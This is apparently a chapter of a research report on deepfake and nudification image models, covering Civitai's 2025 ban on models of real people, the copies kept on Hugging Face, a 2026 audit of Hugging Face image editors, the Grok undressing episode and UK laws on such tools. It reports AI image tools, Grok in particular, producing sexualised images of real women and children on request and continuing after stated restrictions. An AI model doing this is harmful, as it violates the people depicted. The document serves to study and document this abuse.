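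## 2025: payment pressure, bans on models of real people, and copies elsewhere

A model-hosting site can refuse to host what hobbyists make, though it can't stop them from retraining a model at home to produce nudity again. Three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute published a count of models of real people two weeks before Civitai banned such models in May 2025.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) announced the results of the study *Deepfakes on Demand* on 7 May, in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. The study found 34,439 deepfake models on Civitai, with 14,908,183 downloads in total. Eighty percent of the models were LoRAs.

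The researchers collected the records of every model tagged "Celebrity" by its creator. An initial check showed that nearly all of these models were meant to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person, so they counted every model with the tag. The count therefore misses deepfake models without the tag and may include a few models that aren't deepfake models. The researchers generated no pictures, for ethical reasons.

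Creators used the word "celebrity" loosely. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The tags are a poor measure of how many models people wanted for sexual images. About 5,000 models had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw". Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so creators who intended their models for such images had good reason not to say so in the tags.

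The evidence about whom the models depict is much clearer. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups. The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants on Civitai and Hugging Face, and found about 2,080 models of real people, 96 percent of which depicted women. This sample left out models with few downloads, so it mainly represents popular ones.

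The models came from 2,804 uploaders, one of whom had uploaded 975. Half had uploaded only one. Together the models had earned about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents per model.

Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. In the sample, 35 percent of Flux variants on Civitai depicted real people, compared with 11 percent of Stable Diffusion variants. The sample included only models with the base model's name in the title, and hobbyists may have been more likely to write "Flux" in a title while it was new. Even so, the jump suggests that people who make deepfake models switch quickly to a better general model.

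### A rule about pictures, not models

Civitai's policy prohibited "portraying people in any mature or suggestive context", but *Deepfakes on Demand* found that this applied only to content visible on the site. A LoRA of an actress complied if its example images were not mature or suggestive, and the policy did not clearly require her consent to the model itself.

Hugging Face had a stricter rule, prohibiting content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. None of the model descriptions the researchers examined mentioned consent, so the 197 deepfake models in the sample from Hugging Face probably all broke the rule. The sample contained 1,884 from Civitai. The stricter rule may have kept some creators off Hugging Face, or they may have preferred Civitai because their audience was there.

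Civitai told Thorn, the child-safety organisation, that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for AI CSAM and was removing about five to ten such models a month. The Oxford researchers found no models designed for photorealistic pictures of minors. Since Civitai could police these models, it tolerated deepfake models of adults mostly as a matter of policy, not because blocking them was technically difficult.

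### Civitai loses its card payments

Civitai began to change its policy on 23 April 2025. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the new rules banned depictions of incest, self-harm, fetishes involving bodily waste, guns pointed at people, and hypnosis and similar states. Civitai also stopped creators from earning money with content showing real people and made that content harder to find. It still allowed ordinary pornography of invented adults.

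Civitai lost card payments despite its April rules. On 19 May the company announced that it would "pause" them four days later, 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off by Credit*. Users would then be unable to buy Buzz, the site's currency, or start a membership. Civitai urged them to buy annual memberships and large amounts of Buzz before then, and planned to accept cryptocurrency and American bank transfers.

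Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, said the company would remove every model and image based on a real person, including innocent ones. The ban covered fan art of a film character if it had the actor's face. Uploaders would keep access to their files for "a short period of time".

In the April announcement that 404 Media quoted, Civitai cited scrutiny from regulators, legislators and the public, while the journalists attributed the new rules to pressure from payment processors. By May, Civitai was openly blaming the payment companies. It wrote that some of them consider generative AI sites high-risk, especially those that allow sexual content, even if it is legal and moderated. "That policy choice, not anything users did, forced the cutoff," it said.

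Civitai described the ban on real people as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cited the Take It Down Act, which had become law in the United States that week, and the EU's AI Act. The new laws may have made payment companies more nervous, but the American law concerns intimate images, so it does not explain why Civitai also banned ordinary portraits.

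These accounts of what the processors wanted come from Civitai and the journalists who covered it, not from a processor. Civitai had a reason to present an unpopular rule as someone else's decision, but its account is still credible because losing card payments was expensive and the company had defended models of real people until then.

Civitai blamed sexual content for the loss of its card payments, but it removed models of real people and kept most of the pornography. The company evidently considered lawful sexual content more valuable than the models it removed. That fits the record from 2023, when sexual content accounted for far more of the images posted on the site than models of real people did.

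This is nearly a test of whether a hub depends on people who want sexual images, as phone companies in some small countries depended on phone sex. The test is imperfect because Civitai was looking for processors that would accept adult content and may have expected to lose card payments for only a few weeks. It also said it had enough money for months.

### Other hubs, and a divided site

After Civitai's May ban, many of its creators moved their models to Tensor.Art, another hub, according to 404 Media (2025). In July, Tensor.Art announced that it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic models and models of celebrities. Like Civitai, it cited pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* concluded that creators were running out of easy places to host such models.

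On 31 July, Stability AI began prohibiting people from using its models to generate sexually explicit content. The original licence had allowed such content if it was lawful. A company with a public website could not easily ignore the change, and Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would remove Stability AI's core models from its own image generator on 30 July.

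Civitai then separated its sexual content from the part of its business that needed card payments. It turned a safe-for-work view of its site into what it called a "complete, standalone experience", with its own version of Buzz that people could buy by card through Stripe. In April 2026, according to Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, Civitai moved its full catalogue, image generator and adult community to a second domain that accepts only cryptocurrency. Sogni is a competitor advertising to Civitai's customers, so its account needs some caution, but Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* also mention the second domain as a working part of the site.

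In late 2026 Civitai therefore appears to serve two markets under one owner. Lawful sexual content is still available, but paying for it is less convenient. Models of real people did not get a separate site. Civitai said in May 2025 that it was working on ways to verify consent, which might allow some of these models to return.

### What eight hubs were hosting

Removing a model from one hub has less effect if other hubs have copies. The survey of eight hubs by Wang and colleagues is the best evidence of how often this happens. It covers models dated from October 2022 to May 2026, so it includes the first year after Civitai's ban.

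The researchers read the rules of seven hubs and sorted everything that at least one of them prohibited or restricted into ten categories, such as sex, violence and the likenesses of real people. The eighth site, an archive that lists models from other hubs, had no published rules. The researchers then searched the hubs for 99 words, about ten per category, and found 42,906 candidate models. GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, used the descriptions to identify 28,948 that generate images from text, and classified 23,947 of these as advertising something restricted. Two people checked a sample of 500 and found that GPT-5 had classified 90 percent correctly.

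Three of the survey's percentages are easy to misread because they count different things.

| Reported share | Number of models | What the number covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75.74% sexual or nude | about 18,100 | All 23,947 restricted models |
| 40.76% copied across hubs | 9,760 | All 23,947, but 8,318 of the copies are the archive's own entries |
| 11.99% available after a ban | 997 | The archive's 8,318 entries only |

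The first figure is the sexual share of models found by searching for restricted words, so it does not mean that three quarters of all open image models are sexual. Suppose that a hub has 1,000 models, of which 100 are sexual, 20 are violent, and 880 draw landscapes, cars and cartoon animals. A search for restricted words finds only the 120 sexual and violent models. Sexual models then make up 83 percent of the search results but 10 percent of the hub. To learn the true share, researchers would have to collect all the models or a random sample. The earlier study that tried to collect every model on Civitai found a far smaller sexual share.

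The search also counted versions and copies separately, so a popular sexual model with three versions on four hubs could appear twelve times. Much of what it found was fairly mild. The largest group, with 17,499 models, was for sexualised poses, camera angles and props. Only three of the seven hubs with published rules restricted such content.

The search shows that creators advertise sexual content much more often than other kinds of restricted content. Only ten of the 99 search words concerned sex, yet sexual models outnumbered violent ones by about 19 to one.

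The survey found 935 models of real people, 97 percent fewer than the 34,439 in the Oxford study. Civitai's ban must account for some of the difference, but the two studies can't show how much because they used different methods. The Oxford researchers collected everything with a particular tag, whereas Wang and colleagues searched for a few words and then relied on the descriptions. Their search could have missed a LoRA named after an actress if it didn't contain any of those words.

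The figure for copying depends heavily on the archive, where every entry is by definition a copy. On the other seven hubs, 1,442 of the 15,629 restricted models, or about 9 percent, were labeled as coming from elsewhere. The rate varied widely between hubs and was 93 percent at SeaArt, which also archives models from other sites.

The 997 models that remained available after a ban all came from Civitai. They make up 12 percent of the archive's entries but only about 4 percent of the survey's total. Measuring how often banned models survive would also require a list of everything Civitai removed. If it removed 1,000 of the restricted models, almost all survived, but if it removed 30,000, very few did. Some of the 997 may have disappeared from Civitai because their creators deleted them.

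### Did creators move, or did archivists copy?

More of the survey's models date from April 2025 than from any other month. The archive held 62 percent of that month's models, and 79 percent of those had arrived from Civitai on 24 April, the day after the new content rules. Civitai's 451 new restricted models that month were at most the other 38 percent, so the archive must have added at least 730, including nearly 580 on 24 April.

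Civitai received 446 new models in May, only five fewer than in April. These numbers give no sign that developers left in large numbers, although Wang and colleagues describe a mass migration and suggest that the rules influenced where developers chose to publish. The counts may leave out models that Civitai had removed before the researchers searched, which could hide a somewhat larger drop.

The archive's founders set it up to preserve models that disappear from Civitai and other hubs, so a model can appear there without its creator choosing to move it. The entries added on the same day more likely came from a few archivists, or a program that copied them in bulk, than from hundreds of creators acting independently.

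Other findings in the survey suggest that creators did not make most of the copies. Some creators do publish in several places, and 2,093 of the restricted models had links to the same model on another hub. But nearly half of those links led to Civitai, which one would not expect if creators were abandoning it. Four developers tried to prevent copying by adding a long string of politically sensitive Chinese phrases to their model descriptions, so that they could trace copies and strictly moderated hubs might remove them.

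The timing could still be more than a coincidence, because the new rules gave archivists a reason to hurry. Checking what else the archive added on 24 April would be one way to find out. If the share of harmless models was the same as usual, the archive was probably importing Civitai's catalogue in bulk. If most of the new entries were of the kinds that Civitai had just banned, somebody was choosing what to save.

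404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai users began organising on Discord in May to save models of real people, and that the effort sped up once Civitai announced the ban. This effort therefore can't explain the burst in April.

### The copies on Hugging Face

By July 2025 the volunteers had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. All were models of real people, though not all were necessarily for sexual images. Civitai had given uploaders some time to retrieve their files before removing them, which may also have helped the people making copies.

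Hugging Face already prohibited what the volunteers were doing. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models there whose names made clear they were for making porn, and at least one for making sexual images of an actress with a teenage-looking likeness. When Transformer asked about them, a spokeswoman said the company was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and encouraged people to report anything they found. She did not say whether the company searched for such models itself.

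Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of the models' addresses. Hugging Face removed some of the models but left others, and it did not ban the people who had uploaded most of them. A brief further search found many more from the same accounts. Misuse at Hugging Face went beyond these copies. A year later, a European watchdog found that most of the leading image tools it tested there would undress a woman, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

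Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports, which work badly for an archive. Wang and colleagues followed the archive site's download links to 3,820 model files in 942 Hugging Face repositories, the folders where users store files. Eighty percent of the repositories had no description or an empty one, and only 12 percent had the company's warning label for adult content. Someone browsing Hugging Face would have little reason to suspect what the repositories contained.

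But all the files came from just 424 accounts, and a third of the repositories held more than 100 model files each. Two repositories contained the same 9,982 files. A moderator who followed the links and investigated those accounts could have dealt with much of the collection quickly, so the number of uploaders doesn't explain Hugging Face's slow response.

### What removal achieves when copies survive

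Removing the models from Civitai clearly did not make them disappear. They had been downloaded almost 15 million times, so private copies must be very common. But the number of surviving files is a poor measure of what the ban achieved, because it doesn't count the models that people would otherwise have uploaded to Civitai later.

In December 2024, Civitai was receiving new deepfake models at a rate of about 2,400 a month, so the 5,000 that volunteers moved to Hugging Face amount to about two months of uploads. The ban may have prevented more models than the volunteers saved if it kept most later ones off the large hubs, but it achieved much less if creators began sharing the same number of new models elsewhere. To know which happened, researchers would have to count new models everywhere people share them, including private groups. Some of this work continues away from the main hubs, in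 the online community that shares fine-tunes for fake nudes.

Old copies also become less useful over time. LoRAs are tied to their base models, so a collection from early 2025 will not improve when a better base model comes out. Somebody has to train each person's likeness again for the new one. That takes only about 20 pictures, according to *Deepfakes on Demand*, but a person who would download a finished LoRA may not bother to make one.

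404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would "at least temporarily" hamper people who make non-consensual pornography. That seems reasonable, because Civitai had offered models of real people to millions of users, with tags, example pictures and rankings, and creators enjoyed impressing those users. An archive that preserves the files cannot easily replace that audience.

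The archive's higher download counts do not show that people moved there from Civitai. Its restricted models average 23,023 downloads, compared with 1,549 for those on Civitai. But an archive tends to collect models that were already popular, and it may have copied their download counts from the original sites. A few models also raise the average considerably, since the most popular one in the survey had 19 million downloads.

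Commercial services keep some of the models easily available to people who can't run them at home. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the restricted models on two services that generate images for paying customers, and 1,517 of these matched entries in the archive. Unlike volunteer archivists, these companies have to collect payments, so the processors that pressured Civitai could pressure them too.

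Removing specialised variants also leaves the base models unchanged. Wang and colleagues tested 170 restricted models and 18 base models with prompts covering all ten categories, and had another AI model score the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On prompts for content the specialised models advertised, those models averaged 3.42 and the base models 3.07. The gap would probably be wider for a particular person's likeness, which a base model may be unable to produce. For general sexual content, a user who loses access to one variant can often get a similar result from another.

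Removal is more useful for models of real people than for lawful pornography. A LoRA of a private person has few substitutes, and people who know that person are less likely to come across it once it is off a large hub. Pornographic models of invented adults are largely interchangeable, so banning some of them inconveniences lawful users without protecting anyone in particular. Payment companies pressed hubs about both kinds at once, and lawful sexual content stayed on Civitai only because the site chose to treat them differently.

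Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share the hashes of models they have removed. Exact hashes would work well here because archivists aim to keep files unchanged. With a list from Civitai, Hugging Face could have refused identical copies when they were uploaded. Without such a list, the people depicted have to find and report each copy themselves, and the archive site publishes no procedure for requesting removal.

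## 2026: what people ask of hosted image editors

Training a LoRA of a private person takes about 20 photographs of them and a suitable computer. An image editor needs one photograph and one sentence describing the edit. It generates a new picture that keeps the face, pose and background unless the instruction alters them, so the model doesn't have to be trained on that person. If the editor runs on someone else's server, the user doesn't have to install anything either. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* dates the shift to 2023, when people no longer needed technical skill or extensive footage to make a fake nude of a woman they knew.

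If technical difficulty was the main thing holding people back before 2022, requests to hosted editors should show what people want once that difficulty is removed. Two episodes in 2026 provide measurements, one from the model hub Hugging Face and one from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

### What a Space is

Hugging Face stores models and also runs them. A "Space" is a small web application whose creator uploads the code, as Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* explains. Hugging Face runs the code on its own machines, and visitors use the application in a browser. The site had 1.5 million Spaces by July 2026.

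Image models need a powerful graphics processor, and Hugging Face lends one to Spaces for free. According to *Spaces ZeroGPU*, visitors get two minutes of processor time a day without an account and five with a free one. Paying customers can buy more at a dollar for ten minutes, so two minutes is worth about 20 cents. The default share of a processor has 48 gigabytes of memory, more than almost any home graphics card.

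When a Space runs a model, the request and the resulting image pass through Hugging Face's machines. But TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) points out that the platform, the model's publisher, the application's developer and the company supplying the computing may all be different. Each can assume that another is responsible for moderation.

### The audit of July 2026

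The European non-profit AI Forensics examined these editors in the summer of 2026. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) describe a review of the Spaces' code, a test of the models behind them and a record of what visitors asked for. They object to sexual images of real people who did not consent, not to pornography in general.

The code review covered the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generative task, up to 100 in each. A language model, GLM-5.2, then analyzed the code of those that produce images or video (nearly 500, according to a 2026 letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee). Only 3 percent, or about 15, showed any sign of checking the finished picture, and none checked the visitor's words or photograph. Those that did check the picture typically used Stable Diffusion's safety checker from 2022. Visitors to a Space can't switch the checker off,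 but it can't detect whether the person pictured consented.

A code review can't find every safeguard. A developer may have suppressed nudity in the model itself, or the Space may send requests to an outside company that filters them. Hugging Face also offers "protected" Spaces, which anyone can use but whose code only the owner and collaborators can read. GLM-5.2 may have overlooked some checks, and Bouchaud and Semenzin don't report its error rate. Still, if it missed as many as it found, the share of Spaces with checks would be only 6 percent.

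The second test covers part of this gap. The researchers gave the nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces the same plain, six-word request to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven complied. The researchers tried no other wording, so the other two may not be safe either. Stan notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

Nine models is a small sample, though it includes the editors that Hugging Face ranks highest. Press accounts describe a test of Spaces, while the audit describes a test of models. If the researchers ran the models separately from the Spaces, they would have missed any checks that the Spaces added, but the code review suggests there were few such checks.

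### A week of requests

The researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what people ask for. These recorded each request and returned a generic error message instead of a picture. Nothing in the Spaces' names or descriptions suggested sexual use. In a week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model that can read both text and pictures, sorted the requests by type.

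The reported percentages have different bases, so the table converts them into approximate numbers of requests.

| Requests | Reported share | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all | 789 |
| Seeking to undress or sexualise the person shown | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where that person was a woman | 95% of those 655 | 622 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
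| Concerning a recognisable person | 3.6% of all | 39 |

About 61 percent of all requests therefore aimed to sexualise the person in the picture. Other requests were sexual but did not have that aim, and the non-sexual ones were for ordinary edits such as removing a background.

The small number of recognisable people contrasts with earlier records. Actors were the largest group in Civitai's bounties for real people, and the early face swaps mostly showed film stars. Now that an edit needs only one picture, most targets seem to be people only their acquaintances would recognise.

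Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that they don't know how many of the uploaded pictures were AI-generated, so some of the people in them may not exist. Undressing an invented adult is lawful in many countries, and a few users may have uploaded pictures of themselves or of a consenting partner. Many of the 655 requests were probably attempts to make non-consensual images, but they can't all be counted as such.

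### Who finds such a tool, and who tries again

Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73 percent a lower bound on the explicit content that such Spaces process, because they did not advertise their own as sexual. That is reasonable for Spaces that advertise nudity, but less convincing for popular general-purpose editors. A person who wants a background removed can use ChatGPT or the first editor on Hugging Face's list. Someone whom those services have refused has a reason to try an unknown one further down. Sexual requests may therefore make up a larger share of the requests to a new, unknown Space than to a famous one.

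The error message could also have distorted the result. The researchers removed duplicates, but a reworded request counts as a new one. Suppose 100 people visit, and half of them want a sexual edit. If those 50 suspect a filter and each try three wordings, while the other 50 give up after one attempt, the log will hold 150 sexual requests and 50 others. Sexual edits would then make up 75 percent of requests, even though only 50 percent of visitors wanted one.

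The researchers couldn't check for this because they deliberately recorded no accounts, internet addresses or device details. That was probably the right choice, because it protected people who had uploaded private photographs. They could still have looked at only the first request from each visit by giving each visit a temporary random number and deleting it after the count.

Errors by the AI judge, Gemma, could change the figure for requests involving minors much more than the main finding. If a classifier catches a share s of the true cases and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, it reports a share of sp + f(1 − p), where p is the true share. If s is 95 percent and f is 5 percent, a reported 73 percent means a true share of 76 percent, so the main finding hardly changes. Requests involving minors are rarer, so false alarms inflate their reported share proportionally more. If f were 3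 percent for these requests, the reported 6.7 percent would mean a true share of 4 percent, or about 32 requests instead of 53. These error rates are hypothetical. The researchers checked some of Gemma's decisions by hand but did not publish how often it was wrong.

Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) say in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, a follow-up from the same organisation, that "up to 4.5%" of requests targeted children. That would be about 49 requests if the figure is a share of all requests, or 36 if it is a share of only the sexual ones. Either number is alarming for a single week on little-known Spaces.

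### Hugging Face's policy and replies

Hugging Face's rules already prohibited these uses. Its content policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent and all sexual content involving minors. In November 2025, after pressure from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, Hugging Face changed its terms to require account holders to reduce the risks of models they upload, as Medianet (2025) reports. Hugging Face must enforce these terms when it learns of a breach, or eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The new terms concern child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, so a model that undresses adult women breaches the content policy but may not breach them.

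Enforcement was poor before the audit. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that a single user was hosting more than a dozen LoRAs for making fake nudes of political figures. A year earlier, Transformer had investigated accounts that re-uploaded banned models to the site. Most of those accounts still existed, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content. The company did not answer Transformer's questions. That same week, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had celebrated reaching annualised revenue of $100 million, so a lack of money does not obviously explain the poor enforcement.

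AI Forensics showed Hugging Face its findings before publishing them on 28 July. According to WIRED, as cited in the Joint Economic Committee letter, the company acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards. It said it was working on the problem, but that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

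Senator Maggie Hassan, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that letter to Delangue on 30 July. She asked what review a Space went through before the public could use it, how many Spaces the company had found that could make non-consensual images, and how many it had removed. She also asked whether Hugging Face had ever tried the filtering it called impossible, and how a person shown in such an image could report the tool. She wanted answers by 20 August.

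European officials reacted the same week. Brandstätter (2026), in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*, reports that the European Commission said it was examining the findings. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that France's High Commissioner for Children referred the matter to the Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator.

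Hassan's last question points to a weakness in relying on user reports. Visitors can report a pornographic picture uploaded to a public page, but an image editor shows its result only to the person who requested it. The woman in the photograph may never learn that the edited picture exists, let alone which of 1.5 million Spaces produced it.

### Testing the tools instead of every request

In August, Bouchaud and Faddoul answered the claim that moderation was impossible by building a system to find Spaces that can undress people. The system submits a test picture to each editor. One program then checks whether the result is sexual, and another compares the faces to check whether it still shows the same person. The face comparison makes the system more useful than an ordinary nudity detector, which would also flag an editor that can only draw invented adults.

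Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 83 percent of the 55 image-editing Spaces then trending, or about 46, used Gradio, a software framework that lets another program operate them. Those Spaces can therefore be tested automatically, although critics of the audit had argued that Spaces can't be because they consist of arbitrary code. Bouchaud and Faddoul's system found several that could undress people. They concede that it can't operate every Space, that somebody has to decide how similar two faces must be, and that it misses tools that produce images of celebrities from a written description alone.

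Testing a Space occasionally is different from scanning everything that visitors make with it, so this doesn't refute what Hugging Face said. But Hugging Face could test the most popular editors regularly, which would take less work than scanning, and require any that fail the test to either add a check or close. Lawful users would lose fairly little, since the test targets the ability to undress a person in a photograph. The requirement would inconvenience adults who want to edit pictures of themselves, but not those who want erotic drawings.

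The written rules show little sign of change. On 22 August, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, captured a copy of the content policy that was still dated 10 April 2025. This is weak evidence, because a company can change its wording or its enforcement without changing the date. Doubts about enforcement continued into November, when Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones remained. He thought the issue had become more pressing since the chip maker Nvidia bought the company.

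### Grok

Responsibility is divided on Hugging Face, but a single company controlled Grok's image editor. xAI built the model, kept the weights private, ran it on its own servers and owned X, the social network where most people used it. From late December 2025, users replied to photographs of women on X by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok posted the results publicly, often beneath the original photograph.

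The pictures were public, so outsiders could count them. The New York Times estimated how many showed women in a sexualised way. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 pictures and counted sexualised images of men and children as well as women. AI Forensics examined another 20,000 from the last week of December.

| Who counted | Period | Pictures | Finding |
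| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The New York Times | 9 days | 4.4 million | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, sexualised women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days | 4.6 million | About 65%, or 3 million, were sexualised, including some 23,000 of children |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Sample of 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |

The shares differ partly because they rest on different definitions of a sexualised image. Swimwear could count, and a picture alone doesn't show whether the person in it was real or had consented. But even by the lowest estimate, Grok published sexualised pictures of women at a rate of about 200,000 a day.

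Publicity had a large effect. Grok posted about 300,000 pictures in the nine days before 31 December. That day Musk shared some pictures it had made, including one of himself in a bikini, and over the next nine days Grok posted about 14 times as many. The editor was already available, so these users had not been waiting for a better model. Many probably had no previous interest in making such pictures and joined in because they saw others doing it.

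About 0.8 percent of the sexualised pictures in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate showed children, while 6.7 percent of the sexual requests in the Hugging Face log involved them. The two figures are hard to compare because the first covers only pictures Grok produced and the second covers everything people asked for. People may also be more cautious when the result will appear publicly under their own account.

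On 9 January, xAI began letting only paying subscribers request images from Grok on X. This made users easier to identify, but it also meant xAI was charging for a tool that people were using for abuse. On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that it would block such pictures in countries where they are illegal. That month, Australia's regulator, eSafety, opened an investigation into whether people had used Grok to make child sexual exploitation material, according to its *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026).

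The new restrictions were incomplete. Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and told it that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised pictures in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 later that month. The reporters also tried rival chatbots, which refused.

### Openness and moderation

Keeping a model's weights private lets its owner block abusive requests, but the owner still has to choose to do so. Grok's weights are private, and people still abused it on a huge scale. Gemini and ChatGPT are also closed, but they refuse the requests that Grok accepted because their owners chose to block them.

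The Hugging Face audit measured something closer to a hosted service, although its findings are often described as a problem with open models. Visitors to a Space don't handle the weights, and Hugging Face can close the Space at any time. So many unmoderated editors exist because anyone can build one from a downloaded model, but that doesn't explain why Hugging Face gives them free processor time before anyone has tested them.

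The two episodes are too different to show which arrangement causes more harm. Grok had a very large audience on X and its owner promoted it, while the audit's Spaces were obscure and produced nothing. Multiplying the 1,081 requests by the number of editors on Hugging Face wouldn't give a meaningful estimate of total requests, because nobody knows how visitors divide their time among the editors.

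Openness matters most after a company decides to act. xAI can tighten a rule for every user of its image editor at once. If Hugging Face closed every editor that failed a test, people with good hardware could still run the models at home, and commercial undressing services could run them on rented processors. But Hugging Face can close the editors even though the models are open, and people who depend on a browser and two free minutes a day would then lose the easiest option.

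## 2026: laws aimed at the tools

Most laws on abusive sexual images punish the people who make or share them. Police have to find each offender, which is difficult when the pictures are made in private and never posted. In 2026 Britain and the EU also began to penalise those who make or supply the software. A nudification tool, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a nude or sexual image, can serve thousands of people, and its maker usually has to advertise it. But many general image models can produce the same pictures, so each law needs a test to distinguish them from nudification tools.

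Britain first targeted users, making it a crime in February 2026 to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. Parliament had passed the offence in 2025, and according to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), the controversy over Grok prompted the government to bring it into force. The ban on tools began separately, with the government's strategy on violence against women and girls and an amendment by Baroness Bertin, a member of the House of Lords, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026).

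### Britain's offence on nudification tools

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April, and its offence on nudification tools took effect on 29 June. It is now a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use in creating "purported intimate images", which are fakes that look like photographs or films of a real adult. A "thing" can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", so the offence can cover a LoRA as well as a website. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. A director who consents to or connives in a company's offence is also guilty.

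Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use. A disclaimer is therefore not enough to avoid liability. The tags on Civitai's deepfake models suggest that creators rarely admit to a sexual purpose, but a court can consider a model's example pictures, where its creator advertised it and what it does by default.

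Consent is relevant only as a defence, for which the accused must prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to stop people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. An app for adults to alter pictures of themselves therefore falls within the offence unless its maker can prove this. A hosted app could compare the uploaded photograph with a live picture of the user, but someone who publishes a LoRA has no similar way to check who appears in pictures other people make with it.

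A reasonable person would probably not think that the developer of a general open-weight model supplies it for making fake nudes. A hobbyist who trains the same model to undress people and shares the result is clearly covered. Harder cases fall between these two, such as a general-purpose image editor that will undress anyone on request, or a LoRA of an actress shared with only innocent example pictures.

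### What a hub has to know

A company that stores users' files does not commit the offence if it didn't know a file was a nudification tool when the user uploaded it, and removes it promptly after finding out. The exemption covers any service available over the internet, so it includes model hubs. If a woman finds a LoRA made to produce fake nudes of her, she can tell the hub what it is, and the hub then risks prosecution if it leaves the file up.

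The exemption gives hubs a reason not to test their image editors, because a hub that learns an editor can undress people has to remove it. Without testing, a hub can wait for complaints, which are rare because victims seldom know which editor somebody used.

It is also unclear how far the exemption protects a company that runs users' tools. The exemption covers "storing information provided by a user", but Hugging Face also runs the code for its Spaces, and a prosecutor could argue that this goes beyond storage.

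The Home Office published guidance on the offence for police forces on 15 October, three and a half months after the offence took effect. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) describes the guidance as non-statutory, so a court would not have to follow it.

### Models made for child abuse images

Parliament also passed a tougher offence covering tools for making child sexual abuse material. Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will criminalise making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a tool, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Including possession matters because police often find models on a suspect's computer but cannot show who made them.

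Prosecutors will have to show that someone made or adapted the tool for creating these images. People who possessed or supplied it have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Another defence covers people who received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Hubs get the same exemption as they do for nudification tools.

An ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion would not be illegal under this test, even though offenders use it, because its developers did not make it to produce abuse images. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets offenders who optimise models for abuse images. It cites an anonymous web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. The distinction works well for models like these,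 but it is harder to apply to a model that combines a general fine-tune with material from several unknown sources, since investigators may not be able to tell what any of its makers intended.

However, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked these provisions as not in force in August 2026. Under its commencement rules, ministers in London decide when the offence begins in England and Wales, while the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice decide for their own jurisdictions. Making or possessing AI CSAM was already illegal, but according to the factsheet, the fine-tuned models were not. For at least part of 2026, British law therefore banned supplying a tool for making fake nudes of adults but had no equivalent offence in force for a model that made only child abuse images.

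The Act also lets a minister authorise organisations to possess these tools for purposes such as finding out what a model can do, because developers could not otherwise lawfully test whether a model produces such images. The offence itself includes defences for the police, the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom, but a developer or charity needs a minister's authorisation.

### Removal within 48 hours, and a list of images

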